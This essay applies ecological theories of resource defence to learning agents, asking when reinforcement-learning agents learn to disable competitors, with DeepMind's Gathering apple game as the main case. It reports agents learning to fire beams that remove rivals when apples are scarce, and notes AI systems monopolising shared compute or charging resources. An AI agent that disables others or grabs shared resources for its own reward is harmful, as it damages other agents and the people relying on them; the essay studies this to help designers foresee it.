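# When Learning Agents Disable Competitors over Resources: Predictions from the Ecology of Resource Defence

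## What does it mean for a learning agent to disable a competitor?

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind put two software agents into a small simulated world with a patch of apples. Each agent received a reward of 1 for every apple it collected. Each could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a fixed time. Hits earned no reward, but the agents still learned to fire often when apples were scarce.

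An agent disables a competitor when it does anything that stops the competitor from using a resource, temporarily or permanently. It might remove the competitor, block its way, expel it from an area or kill it. The definition depends on the act's effect and doesn't require anger or intention. This makes it easier to apply to the DeepMind agents, because their networks had by default two hidden layers of 32 units each, and it is hard to say what anger would be in such a network.

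Animals also disable competitors. Behavioural ecologists, who study how an animal's behaviour fits its surroundings, have long modelled when an animal gains by driving others away from food or space. If those models also fit trained agents, they could help a designer foresee attacks that are not directly rewarded.

### How a reward for apples can lead to an attack

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward computed by the designer's program. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns what it observes into an action, so that it collects more reward over time. The designer does not write the goal into the agent. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze, where a reward of −1 at every time step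 pushes the agent towards the shortest path.

A learning agent gives less weight to later rewards. If r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that only the immediate reward counts when γ is 0. The closer γ is to 1, the longer the agent's planning horizon. Suppose an agent can give up one apple now to get two extra apples fifty steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the default in the DeepMind experiment, the later apples are worth 2 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 1.2 apples now, so the trade is worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth about a hundredth of an apple, so it is not. The trade is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above roughly 0.986. Attacking a rival often involves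 the same kind of trade, a small loss now for a larger gain later.

The textbook theory covers a single agent in a world that follows fixed rules. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, call that framework inappropriate for several learners, because each learner's environment then includes others that adapt. The usual replacement is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of a set of states, a transition rule, and a set of actions and a reward function for each player. At each step, all players act at once. The transition rule then determines the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, possibly with some randomness, and each player receives its own reward. In the version that Leibo and colleagues used, each player also sees only part of the state.

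In such a game, an action that brings no immediate reward can still matter a great deal, because it changes the state from which the next steps start. Firing the beam at a rival is an example. Each DeepMind agent kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted reward that would follow if it took action a in situation s. Training moved this estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. The agents acted at random at the start of training, so now and then a shot hit by luck. For the shot that removes the rival, r is zero, but the agent then has the apples to itself. Once it has learned that such situations bring many apples, the second term raises the estimate for the shot. A step towards an apple gains its value in the same way.

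The two agents were independent learners. Each learned from its own reward, treated the other as part of the environment, and did not reason about what the other was learning. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a form of bounded rationality. As the second agent learns, the first experiences only a gradual change in how its environment behaves. Such an agent can learn to remove a rival without representing it as a rival. It only needs to learn that a run of apples tends to follow when the beam hits certain coloured squares.

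### Attack as a means and conflict by design

Instrumental aggression is attack that earns no reward itself but that an agent learns because it raises later reward. The term is best kept for games in which the rival's loss is not part of the attacker's reward. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is by definition the other side's loss, so a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a defeat gains from whatever hurts its opponent's chances. Racing is close to zero-sum. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained drones with a reward for winning a race, and the drones learned to overtake and to block. Blocking earned no reward itself, but the reward for winning depended on the rival's defeat, so the blocking is better not called instrumental aggression.

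How much an agent values a rival's reward can be a matter of degree. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of test games, some of which still include a beam for driving others off, and compares several ways of distributing reward. Under one of these schemes, each agent keeps a fraction of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other players. The value to an agent of another player's apple, relative to one of its own, then ranges from 0, when every agent keeps all its reward, to 1, when all share equally. In a zero-sum game it would be −1. For the DeepMind agents it is 0, so an apple a rival collects matters to them only because they can no longer collect it themselves.

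At −1 the designer has built the conflict into the reward, and an agent that never harms its opponent's chances has failed at the task. The main open question is how well it learns to do so. At 0 an agent can score well without touching its rival, and the same reward function can lead to peaceful harvesting in one environment and constant firing in another. Ecological models might help here because the difference has to come from the environment.

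This situation is also common outside games. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) lists charging slots, relay bandwidth and traffic priority among the finite resources that AI-controlled devices compete for. A company that builds such a device will presumably reward it for charging its own battery, not for keeping other batteries empty.

### Competing with and without interference

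Competitors can do each other a good deal of harm without attacking, just by using up a resource they both need. Ecologists call this exploitation competition. In interference competition, competitors act directly on each other to keep the resource. DeLong and Vasseur (2011), in *Mutual interference is common and mostly intermediate in magnitude*, distinguish the two by what happens to the resource. Exploitation reduces the amount left, while under interference the resource is still there but other individuals make it harder to reach.

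An invasive lizard in Lisbon provides an example of exploitation. In *Getting ahead*, Damas-Moreira, Riley and colleagues (2020) housed native green Iberian wall lizards with Italian wall lizards, which arrived in the city around 1998. Each enclosure held a pair of each species, and the researchers put out twelve mealworms every other day. The invaders reached the food dishes first and ate more. Fights and thefts were too rare for statistical analysis, and the two species even basked in contact with each other. The harm to the natives was modest over the single week of mixed housing. They gained about as much weight as they had among their own kind, while the invaders' gain rose from 4.9 to 8.7 per cent of body weight. The researchers suspect that the effect would be larger in the wild, where food can run short.

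The same invader behaved differently in an earlier laboratory experiment by Downes and Bauwens, where young Italian wall lizards were dominant and aggressive towards another native species, from Croatia. Interference is therefore not a fixed trait of the animal. Damas-Moreira and colleagues suggest that food supply, population density and the behaviour of the native species may determine which kind of competition appears, and any forecast for learning agents would have to be based on similar conditions.

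Animals can also interfere with competitors without fighting. In the deserts of the American Southwest, two species of harvester ant compete for seeds. *Nest-plugging* (1988) describes how workers of *Novomessor cockerelli* go out early in the morning and fill the nest entrances of *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* with sand. The blocked colony starts its day one to three hours late. Its foraging shifts towards midday, when the heat drives the ants back underground, and it does not make up the loss by foraging faster. Barton, Sanders and Gordon (2002), in *The Effects of Proximity and Colony Age on Interspecific Interference Competition*, found that colonies nearer to the pluggers were plugged more often. Nest-plugging closely resembles the beam because it puts a competitor out of action for a limited time and the act itself brings no food to the ants that do it. Any gain has to come later, from seeds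 that the late colony fails to collect.

Interference seems to be widespread, at least in the systems that biologists have measured. In the models that DeLong and Vasseur reviewed, the rate at which a forager meets food is proportional to R × Cᵐ, where R is the density of food, C is the number of foragers, and the exponent m is 0 if foragers do not get in each other's way and negative if they do. Of 35 estimates from methods that they regard as unbiased, only one was statistically compatible with 0, and the median was −0.7. At that value, doubling the number of foragers cuts each one's rate of meeting food by about 38 per cent at the same density of food. However, passive contact also lowers foraging rates, so m can be strongly negative even in a population where no forager disables another.

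AI agents that share a computer system can compete in both ways. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes aggregate over-demand from monopolization. In over-demand, many agents each request too much computing power, bandwidth or memory and together overload the system. In monopolization, a few agents capture most of these resources. Over-demand is exploitation competition. Monopolization could be either kind. It is exploitation if the few agents only request resources sooner than others, and interference if they lock others out.

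### What a forecast would have to contain

Ecological models may apply to trained agents because evolution and learning both make successful behaviour more frequent. Natural selection spreads heritable behaviour that leaves more offspring, over generations. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to more reward, over the course of training. Neither process requires the animal or agent to understand why the behaviour succeeds. Leibo and colleagues also mention a link to learning within an animal's lifetime, because their type of algorithm is generally considered the leading candidate theory of how animals form habits. Evolution and reinforcement learning also differ in ways that could break the analogy, so the similarity justifies testing the models on agents but not yet relying on them.

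Four ecological variables have fairly clear counterparts in a simulated world. Resource density is how much of the resource appears per unit of space and time, which the designer of the apple world sets through how fast apples grow back. Defendability is how easily one competitor can keep others away, which depends, for instance, on whether the apples are scattered or in a room with one door. It helps determine economic defendability, the condition that a competitor gains more than it loses by excluding others from a resource. The cost of fighting includes injury for an animal, but for an agent that cannot be hurt, much of it is opportunity cost, the apples it forgoes while it chases, aims or guards. Inequality between competitors is mainly a difference in fighting ability, the chance of winning an all-out fight, which ecologists call resource-holding potential.

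These variables leave out how capable the agents are. The results of Leibo and colleagues count against adding capability as a single variable, because changes that could each be described as making an agent "more capable" had opposite effects on how often it fired. Agents fired more when they had a higher discount factor or a larger network. They fired less when they trained on a larger store of past experience, probably because extra experience of the rival helped them dodge more than it helped them aim.

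It is safer to divide capability into accuracy of attack, planning horizon, network or model size, and prediction of rivals. An agent may plan far ahead and still shoot badly, or predict a rival's next move and use the prediction only to avoid it. The division is a little untidy, because size is a precondition of skill more than a skill, and the discount factor sets how much later reward counts in training, not how well the agent can work out how to get it. But an experimenter can set or measure each of the four separately and see which ones affect the rate of attack.

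A useful prediction about whether agents will learn to attack can be made in advance from measurable features of their environment. For example, one might predict that agents will learn to attack if apples take longer than a certain number of steps to grow back. The regrowth time is a number in the program, so a training run can prove the prediction wrong. Predicting only that slower regrowth will bring more attacks is weaker but still testable. The claim that agents attack when attacking benefits them fits almost any outcome, because one usually finds out whether attacking was beneficial by watching what the agents learned. A useful prediction must also identify conditions under which the agents will leave each other alone. Otherwise, a forecaster who expected attacks everywhere would do very well on experiments designed to produce conflict.

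## When does it pay an animal to defend a resource?

In the early 1960s, ornithologists still disagreed about the purpose of a territory, an area that an animal defends against others. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964), Jerram Brown asked instead when an individual bird gains more than it loses by defending a resource. Brown's first condition was that birds must be competing for the resource, meaning that they could use more of it than there is. The second was that a bird must be able to secure it through aggression without losing too much time, energy and opportunity or risking too much injury. Brown called such a resource economically defendable.

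Brown stated this balance in words. Later ecologists usually compare defence with a peaceful alternative, as Goldberg, Grant and Lefebvre do in *Effects of the temporal predictability and spatial clumping of food* (2001). An animal should then defend a resource when

B − C > A

where B is the gain from having the resource to itself, C is the cost of keeping others away, and A is the net gain from the best alternative, either sharing the resource or going elsewhere. It is not enough for B to exceed C. An animal that gains 10 units from exclusive use and spends 4 on defence is left with 6, so it should share if sharing brings 7.

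Two of Brown's cases fail this test for different reasons. Brandt's cormorant nests on Pacific cliffs and feeds at sea, where it could hardly keep other birds away from the fish. C is too high however scarce the fish become, so the cormorant defends only a few feet around its nest. A male sage grouse could guard a feeding area, but food is so plentiful in the breeding season that he would gain nothing by keeping others out. Yet males fight over small display grounds until their plumage is bloody, because females mostly mate with the dominant males there. An animal's peacefulness over one resource is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave over another.

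For birds that feed and breed in one large territory, Brown expected little or no defence where food is dense and birds are few. Where both are sparse, the main reason to fight is food. Where both are dense, Brown suggested that an aggressive bird may gain no extra food but has a purely relative advantage, because it keeps less aggressive birds from breeding and so its own kind of behaviour spreads. The DeepMind agents had no such motive because they were rewarded only for their own apples.

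Brown also insisted that defence must benefit the individual on balance, and rejected a theory that territories evolved to keep populations from growing too large. An attack can benefit the attacker and still reduce the total that all competitors collect.

### The sunbird's energy budget

Frank Gill and Larry Wolf tested this reasoning with measurements from Kenya, published in 1975. Gill told Sridhar in *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975* (2020) that Brown's papers had been seminal for the project. Gill and Wolf studied the golden-winged sunbird, a nectar feeder of about 15 grams that defends patches of flowers at some times and shares them at others. A sunbird can starve if it goes a day without feeding, so a bad decision about defence should quickly affect its energy balance.

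*Modeling Resource Competition*, a set of course notes from the College of the Holy Cross, reworks the calculation. A sunbird uses about 0.4 kilocalories an hour when sitting, 1.0 when foraging and 3.0 when chasing intruders, and it needs about 13 kilocalories (13,000 calories) a day. Each flower visit takes 1.5 seconds, and a microlitre of nectar contains 0.7 calories. If the average flower holds V microlitres, the bird has to visit 13,000 ÷ (0.7V) flowers a day, which takes 7.74 ÷ V hours.

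Defence raises V, because nectar builds up in flowers that other birds no longer drain. If it raises V from 2 to 3 microlitres, the time the bird needs for foraging falls from 3.87 to 2.58 hours. Sitting uses 0.6 kilocalories an hour less than foraging, so the bird saves about 0.77 kilocalories by sitting for the 1.29 hours it no longer needs to forage. Chasing uses 2.6 kilocalories an hour more than sitting, so the bird can defend for up to 0.77 ÷ 2.6 hours, or about 18 minutes a day, before defence uses more energy than it saves. The same calculation for other nectar levels gives the following results.

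| Nectar per flower, undefended → defended (microlitres) | Foraging time saved (hours a day) | Energy saved (kilocalories a day) | Defence the bird can afford (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 3.87 | 2.32 | 54 |
| 2 → 3 | 1.29 | 0.77 | 18 |
| 2 → 4 | 1.94 | 1.16 | 27 |
| 4 → 6 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 9 |

Raising the nectar level from 2 to 3 microlitres or from 4 to 6 is a 50 per cent increase, but the second increase justifies only half as much time spent on defence. In general, defence is worthwhile if it takes less than about 107 × (1/V₁ − 1/V₂) minutes a day, where V₁ is the nectar level without defence and V₂ the level with it. Even if the defended flowers were infinitely rich, the limit would be 107 ÷ V₁ minutes. A bird that needs 17 minutes a day to defend its flowers should therefore never do so once undefended flowers hold more than about 6.3 microlitres.

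Gill and Wolf's birds spent roughly 17 minutes on defence. This is close to the predicted limit of 18 minutes, so they gained only about 0.04 kilocalories out of 13 by defending. A small error could reverse the result, and Gill and Wolf had to estimate the energy rates from other species. If sitting used 0.5 kilocalories an hour instead of 0.4, the limit would fall below 16 minutes. The defended flowers may also have been better to begin with. The calculation also leaves out injury and anything else a bird might do with the time it saves.

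Gill and Wolf provided stronger evidence a few years later in *Nectar Loss by Golden-winged Sunbirds to Competitors*. They marked up to 100 flower heads in each plot and recorded every bird that visited them over four-hour mornings. Territorial males lost about 8 per cent of the available nectar to other birds, while males without territories lost between 36 and 46 per cent. To make up for the losses, territorial males had to forage 17 per cent longer and the others 72 per cent longer. These figures measure the benefit of exclusion, but most of the territorial data come from 1973 and most of the non-territorial data from 1975, so other differences between the two years may have affected the comparison.

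The change between the years fits the theory. In the dry summer of 1973, flowers were scarce and some males defended them strongly. In 1975, a wetter year, sunbirds got 2.7 microlitres per flower without defending and generally left the flowers undefended. By the earlier model, a defender would have needed 4.0 microlitres per flower to break even if defence took 2 per cent of its time, and 5.5 if it took 3 per cent. The flowers would have yielded 4.4 with no competitors, and a defender that lost the usual 8 per cent to competitors would have got about 4.0, so at best it would have broken even. On some days undefended flowers yielded only 1 to 1.5 microlitres, and sunbirds did occasionally defend flowers that year.

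### A lower and an upper threshold

The sunbirds stopped defending when nectar was plentiful. We can also expect animals not to defend a very poor resource. *Threshold model of feeding territoriality* (Carpenter and MacMillen, 1975) combines the two expectations in a model for nectar-feeding birds. Its main variable is productivity, the energy the flowers produce per day, which corresponds to resource density in a simulated world.

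Let P be the daily production of the flowers within a bird's reach, N the energy the bird needs per day if it does not defend them, and T the additional energy it needs per day if it does. The bird gets a share s of the production without defending the flowers and a larger share d if it defends them.

A defender has to cover both its ordinary needs and the cost of defence, so dP must be at least N + T. If P is below (N + T)/d, even the defended flowers can't support their owner, and the bird does better to leave. At the other end, a bird that does not defend gets sP. Once P is above N/s, this meets its needs without any fighting. Defence should therefore occur only when

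(N + T)/d < P < N/s

The sunbird figures illustrate the size of this range, although they come from different seasons. N is 13 kilocalories, and 17 minutes of chasing used an extra 0.74 kilocalories. If an owner keeps 92 per cent of the nectar and a bird without a territory gets 64 per cent, the lower threshold is about 15 kilocalories a day and the upper threshold about 20. If intruders took only 10 per cent of the nectar from undefended flowers, the upper threshold would drop to 14.4, below the lower one, and defence would not be worthwhile at any productivity.

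Carpenter and MacMillen tested the model by comparing the energy that flowers produced over 24 hours with the energy budgets of territorial and non-territorial Hawaiian honeycreepers. The results agreed with the model. Productivity did more to determine whether a bird established a territory than intruder pressure or the distribution of flowers. There is also some evidence for a lower threshold among the sunbirds. The territorial males' lowest intakes, less than 2 microlitres per flower, came just before they abandoned their territories.

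This upper threshold exists because a bird's need is limited, so food beyond N is assumed to be worth nothing, or at least not worth a fight. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for every apple has no such limit. It gains from defending whenever dP − T > sP, which is the same as P > T/(d − s), so there is a lower threshold but no upper one. If d, s and T stay constant, more apples would only make defence more attractive.

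An upper threshold returns if the agent can't collect apples faster than some maximum rate H, even though the reward has no counterpart to the bird's daily need. Once sP is above H − T, the agent already collects so much alongside its rivals that it would lose more by excluding them than it could gain. Rich patches may also attract more intruders and so raise T, which College of the Holy Cross gives as a second reason why sunbirds tolerate intruders at high nectar levels. Anyone who applies the threshold model to learning agents therefore needs to know how fast an agent can harvest and how many rivals will come.

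The number of competitors can produce a similar rise and fall in defence. When there are few, an animal loses little to them and has little reason to chase them. With more competitors it loses more, and defence becomes worthwhile. With very many, chasing them all takes more time and energy than the resource is worth. Attacks should therefore be most frequent at an intermediate density of competitors, which ecologists call a dome-shaped pattern.

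### When the rivals also choose

In the models so far, intruders arrive at a given rate, chasing them takes a given amount of time and energy, and only the owner chooses how to respond. But intruders also make choices, and whether challenging an owner is worthwhile depends on how owners tend to respond. Biologists use game theory to analyse such situations. They look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can outperform once most of the population uses it. Many of their models of fights over food build on the Hawk-Dove game, in which each contestant either fights or gives way.

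Dubois, Giraldeau and Grant (2003), in *Resource defense in a group-foraging context*, noticed that resource defence theory and game-theoretic models made different predictions. Resource defence theory, which grew out of Brown's argument, typically predicts that aggression per animal first rises and then falls as food increases, and also as the number of competitors increases. Game-theoretic models predicted that aggression only rises with more competitors and only falls with more food.

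They built a game to find out whether the two could be reconciled. One animal finds a clump of food and others try to join it, and the animals differ in competitive ability. The amount the finder eats before any others arrive is called the finder's advantage. If contests involve only two animals at a time, aggression rises with competitor density, as in the earlier games, probably because joiners arrive sooner, when there is more food left to fight over. If several competitors can challenge for the same clump, both the benefits and the costs of defence rise with density, and aggression follows the dome-shaped pattern, rising and then falling.

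So a forecaster has to consider how many rivals can contest one resource at once, as well as how many there are. In a world with only two agents, like the apple game, neither can face more than one challenger.

In the 2003 model, aggression over food always declines as the density of clumps increases, so the relationship is not dome-shaped. An animal that can soon find another clump loses little by giving one up, and it misses out on more food for every minute it spends fighting.

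In groups of more than two, some animals can also benefit from a fight between others. *Distraction Sneakers Decrease the Expected Level of Aggression within Groups* (Dubois, Giraldeau and colleagues, 2004) models "sneakers", which feed while others fight. Suppose a clump holds ten items and the finder eats two before the others arrive. If chasing off three challengers takes three units of time and one sneaker eats an item per unit, the winner returns to five items instead of eight. In this model, the share of fighters falls as the number of competitors grows, because fights take longer and sneakers eat more. The share rises with richer clumps, because more is left for the winner.

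The share of fighters in the sneaker model never reaches zero, because if all the others give way, a single fighter gets the whole contested part of the clump without fighting. Universal peace is therefore unstable. This is a much more pessimistic result than Brown's, in which defence disappears when it brings no net benefit. Yet many animals that feed in groups do share food without open aggression. Dubois and Giraldeau (2003), in *The Forager's Dilemma*, suggest that the games fail to explain this partly because they usually consider a single contest, while real group members tend to meet the same opponents repeatedly.

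### Taking and defending are different decisions

An owner and a challenger may value the same food equally and still face different choices. An owner that gives way loses food it already has, while a challenger that gives way can go on searching. Dubois and Giraldeau (2005), in *Fighting for resources*, argue that earlier models left out this difference when they predicted more frequent fighting over more defendable resources. A fight requires one animal to try to take the resource and another to resist. If owners can hold a resource very easily, challengers may stop trying, so there may be few fights over a resource that one animal completely controls.

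Their model therefore distinguishes the frequency of aggression from aggressiveness, an individual's readiness to use it. As group size increases, the frequency rises and then falls, while aggressiveness declines slightly, so the initial rise must come from more frequent occasions to fight. Likewise, in experiments with learning agents, a rise in beam-use rate may mean that agents have become quicker to attack a rival they meet, or only that they meet rivals more often. A low rate may mean that the agents are at peace, or that one has already driven the others off.

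In this model, fights become more frequent as clumps of food become richer, though at a slowing rate, and at high richness individuals become less aggressive. More numerous clumps increase both the frequency of fights and aggressiveness. By contrast, denser clumps always reduced aggression in the 2003 paper, which Dubois and Giraldeau also worked on. The 2005 model also includes predators. Greater danger from predators makes individuals more aggressive but raises the frequency of fights only slightly.

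Vahl, van Doorn and Weissing compared seven papers with models of this family in *Why do foragers fight for food?* They found that small differences in assumptions, especially about how flexibly an animal can behave, often lead similar models to different predictions. In the 2003 model, competitor density affects aggression only by changing the finder's advantage. The 2005 model also lets animals choose between finding food and exploiting others' finds. More clumps may then mean more finds to exploit. That would explain why fights become more frequent, but it does not obviously explain why individuals become more willing to fight.

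Predictions about the effect of competitor density differ even more. Some of the models that Vahl and colleagues compared predict more conflict when competitors meet more often, some predict less, and some predict no effect. In their own more systematic model, animals generally adjust their aggression according to whether they are searching for food or already handling it. The model can also have more than one stable outcome under the same ecological conditions. If this is true of learning agents, two training runs in the same environment could end with different levels of aggression, and measuring food or density beforehand would not predict which run would be more aggressive.

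### How well the dome fits real animals

Goldberg and colleagues tested these predictions on wild Zenaida doves in Barbados. At a harbour where grain often spills, the doves feed in flocks of up to 120 with little fighting. Nine kilometres away, doves of the same species defend territories all year. The observers recorded 1.08 aggressive acts per bird per half-minute there, compared with 0.41 at the harbour. This suggests that food supply influences aggression, but the two sites also differ in other ways.

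The researchers therefore varied the food supply at six places in the harbour. They put out 40 millilitres of seed either in an 8 by 8 centimetre square or across a 6 by 6 metre area. They did this either at two o'clock every day for two weeks or at irregular times on 14 of 24 days. Each place received all four combinations in turn. An observer followed one bird at a time and counted its chases, fights and threats, as well as the other doves within five metres.

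Aggression was highest when the seed was both concentrated and predictable. Only in this case did aggression clearly rise and then fall as the number of competitors grew. It peaked at about five competitors, although it rose slightly again at the highest numbers. When the seed was concentrated but unpredictable, aggression increased markedly when there were many competitors. When the seed was spread out and predictable, aggression rose steadily with the number of competitors. When it was spread out and unpredictable, the number of competitors had no significant effect.

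These results partly fit the reconciliation that Dubois, Giraldeau and Grant proposed two years later. The dome appeared at a patch the size of a coaster, where several doves can challenge for the food. On seed scattered over 36 square metres, contests between two birds are more likely, and aggression rose steadily when the feeding time was predictable. The large increase in aggression in crowds at concentrated but unpredictable seed does not fit. The evidence on density is also weaker than the evidence on food, because the researchers controlled the food but not the number of doves, which chose where to feed.

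The experiment also shows why a forecast based on a single variable can fail. In Barbados, making food more predictable significantly increased aggression only when the food was concentrated. Resource defence theory generally treats such features one at a time. Drawing on earlier reviews, including Grant's from 1993, Goldberg and colleagues list several features besides competitor density that determine whether a resource is economically defendable. These are its average abundance, how unevenly it is spread over space and time, and how predictable the good places and times are.

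Studies of territory size have had mixed results. Eberhard and Ewald (1994) describe two species of reef fish whose territories shrank when experimenters added competitors but did not change with the food supply. Rufous hummingbirds enlarged their territories when there were fewer flowers, but did not change how much time they spent on defence. An animal can adjust the size of its territory instead of its rate of attack, so both results are consistent with economic defendability, but they make it harder to infer territory size from rate of attack, or the reverse.

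Animals also defend areas for reasons other than food. Armstrong, in *Economics of Breeding Territoriality in Male Calliope Hummingbirds*, followed breeding males for two months and could not explain their territories as a direct or indirect defence of energy. Ehrlich and Dobkin (1988), in *Optimally Foraging Hummers*, report that hummingbird territories in part of Colorado were unusually large in 1986, when there were few birds and nectar was superabundant. The males were apparently trying to improve their chances of mating. These cases conflict with the energy models more than with Brown's theory, which covers mates as well as food. The problem is smaller for an agent with a reward function, because the designer knows exactly what counts as a gain.

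A more recent study of people, Parker, Parker and Codding's *When to defend?*, compared groups of Numic foragers in and around the Great Basin of North America. Groups that relied on dense foods that yielded little for the time spent on them lived in smaller territories and more often treated resources as private. The explanation is that such foods keep people foraging longer in one place and travelling less, which makes the territory smaller and easier to defend and each unit of land more valuable. The amount of food alone would not have predicted this, because the return on foraging time also mattered.

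The tests support the general comparison of benefits and costs better than any particular curve. The sunbirds and honeycreepers responded to productivity roughly as the energy models predict. In Barbados, one of the four treatments gave good support for a peak in aggression at intermediate competitor density, and that treatment combined two conditions that favour defence. Dubois and Giraldeau consider most experimental findings consistent with their 2005 model, but call for explicit tests that measure frequency and aggressiveness separately. The table shows the direction in which each model predicts aggression will change when one variable increases. A dash means that the comparison here gives no prediction.

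| What increases | Resource defence theory | Finder–joiner game, Dubois and colleagues 2003 | Sneaker game, Dubois and colleagues 2004 | Defend-or-take game, Dubois and Giraldeau 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food abundance (number of clumps in the games) | Rises, then falls | Falls | – | Frequency and aggressiveness rise |
| Food per clump | – | – | Share of fighters rises | Frequency rises ever more slowly; aggressiveness falls at high richness |
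| Number of competitors | Rises, then falls | Rises in contests between two; rises, then falls with several challengers | Share of fighters falls | Frequency rises, then falls; aggressiveness falls slightly |
| Danger from predators | – | – | – | Frequency rises slightly; aggressiveness rises |

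## Do learning agents attack when resources are scarce?

The ecological models disagree about whether more food should lead to more fighting or less. For learning agents, the main evidence comes from Gathering, an apple game from Leibo and colleagues. They trained agents under a range of apple supplies to test whether conflict would emerge when apples were scarce, so their results show a trend in attacks as supply changes, not only that attacks can happen.

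### The Gathering experiment

In Gathering, two agents compete for the same apples on a two-dimensional grid. At each step, an agent sees a window of coloured squares, 16 deep and 21 wide, and can step in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire its beam or stand still. Collected apples grow back after a set number of steps. The beam travels straight ahead of the agent. Hits earn no reward, so competition over the apples is the only possible motive for firing.

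The researchers varied the regrowth time of the apples, which determines resource density, and the removal time, which is the number of steps an agent spends out of the game after being hit twice. They trained agents in each environment for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and then compared beam-use rates. They calculated the rate by dividing the number of times the agents fired by the time both agents were in the game. Without that division, long removals would have made the agents look more peaceful than they were, because an agent on its own has no one to shoot.

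An agent that acted entirely at random would fire on one step in eight. By the end of training, the agents still chose a random action 10 per cent of the time, so random actions alone would make them fire on about 1.25 per cent of steps. A firing rate well above that has to come from learning.

The agents became highly aggressive where apples grew back slowly or removals lasted a long time, and were less aggressive where apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the beam-use rate, it almost always raised it. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for a general audience, reports that the rate rose with scarcity in both small and large networks.

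At the other extreme, where apples grew back very fast, even agents with a long planning horizon did not learn to attack. Leibo and colleagues explain that a single agent could not collect apples as fast as they grew back. A rival therefore took nothing that the agent could have used.

The paper labels the removal time "conflict-cost", but the agent that gets hit bears this cost. A longer removal gives the agent that fires more time alone with the apples, so it counts as a benefit in Brown's comparison. This is why a higher "conflict-cost" went with more fighting in Gathering, even though ecological models predict less fighting when fighting costs more.

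This evidence is cleaner than that from most field studies because the experimenters set both variables themselves, but it comes from only two agents in one game with one type of learning algorithm. The paper shows the rates only in graphs and does not give a regrowth time at which attacks begin.

### Greed and fear

Leibo and colleagues also worked out what kind of conflict the agents were in. Game theorists use four payoffs to describe a simple conflict in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S.

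Such a game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

- R > P, so both do better by cooperating than by defecting.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation is better than being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation is better than taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R, which Leibo and colleagues call greed, or P > S, which they call fear.

A prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear. The paper's textbook example has R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, but two defectors get 1 each instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating.

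No single move in Gathering amounts to cooperating or defecting, so the researchers compared whole policies. They took cooperators from environments with plentiful apples and short removals, and defectors from environments with scarce apples and long removals. For each combination of regrowth and removal time, they matched these agents against each other in repeated episodes until the average rewards settled, which gave them an empirical payoff matrix.

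Some of these matrices did not describe a social dilemma, and most of the rest were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed was present because an agent that removed a peaceful rival could take all the apples. Fear was present because two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none.

An idealised case shows how large greed and fear can be. Suppose L apples appear per step and one agent alone can collect all of them. Two peaceful agents get L/2 each. If one agent permanently keeps a peaceful rival out, it gets nearly L and the rival gets nothing. Two attackers that take perfect turns average a little under L/2 each, because aiming takes time. Greed and fear are both worth about L/2. The third condition, 2R > T + S, holds only because of the time lost to aiming. When apples are this scarce, an attack mostly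 transfers apples from one agent to the other and wastes few. An attack wastes more when apples are somewhat more plentiful, because a lone agent cannot collect everything its absent rival would have taken.

The payoff matrices are limited as a forecast because they show what an agent would gain by switching from one ready-made policy to another, both taken from other environments. An independent learner starts with random actions and has to discover how to aim, so it may not discover when aggression would benefit it.

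### When does an attack pay?

A short, simplified calculation can show where attacks should stop. It was made for this comparison and does not come from Leibo and colleagues or the ecological literature.

Two foragers share a flow of L apples per step, and each can collect at most m per step. An attack takes k steps, during which the attacker collects nothing. It has probability p of succeeding, and a successful attack removes the rival for N steps, so the attacker gets an average of pN steps alone. The calculation ignores discounting.

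Suppose first that L is below m, so that one forager could collect everything. Each gets L/2 when they share, and a forager on its own gets L. The attacker therefore gains L/2 for every step alone and gives up L/2 for every step of the attack. Attacking pays if

pN × L/2 > k × L/2

or simply pN > k. The density of apples cancels out. If an attack brings more time alone than it takes, it pays in a poor world as well as in a slightly richer one.

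Now suppose that L is between m and 2m. A forager on its own can collect only m, so it gains m − L/2 per step. Attacking pays if

pN × (m − L/2) > k × L/2

which is the same as

L < 2m × pN/(pN + k)

From L = 2m upwards, each forager already collects as fast as it can with the rival present, and an attack gains nothing.

For example, suppose m is 0.2, so a forager can collect one apple every five steps. Suppose also that a removal lasts 25 steps, an attack takes 5 steps and half of all attacks succeed. Then pN is 12.5, which is more than 5, so attacking is worthwhile at every density up to the limit of 0.4 × 12.5/17.5, or 0.286 apples per step.

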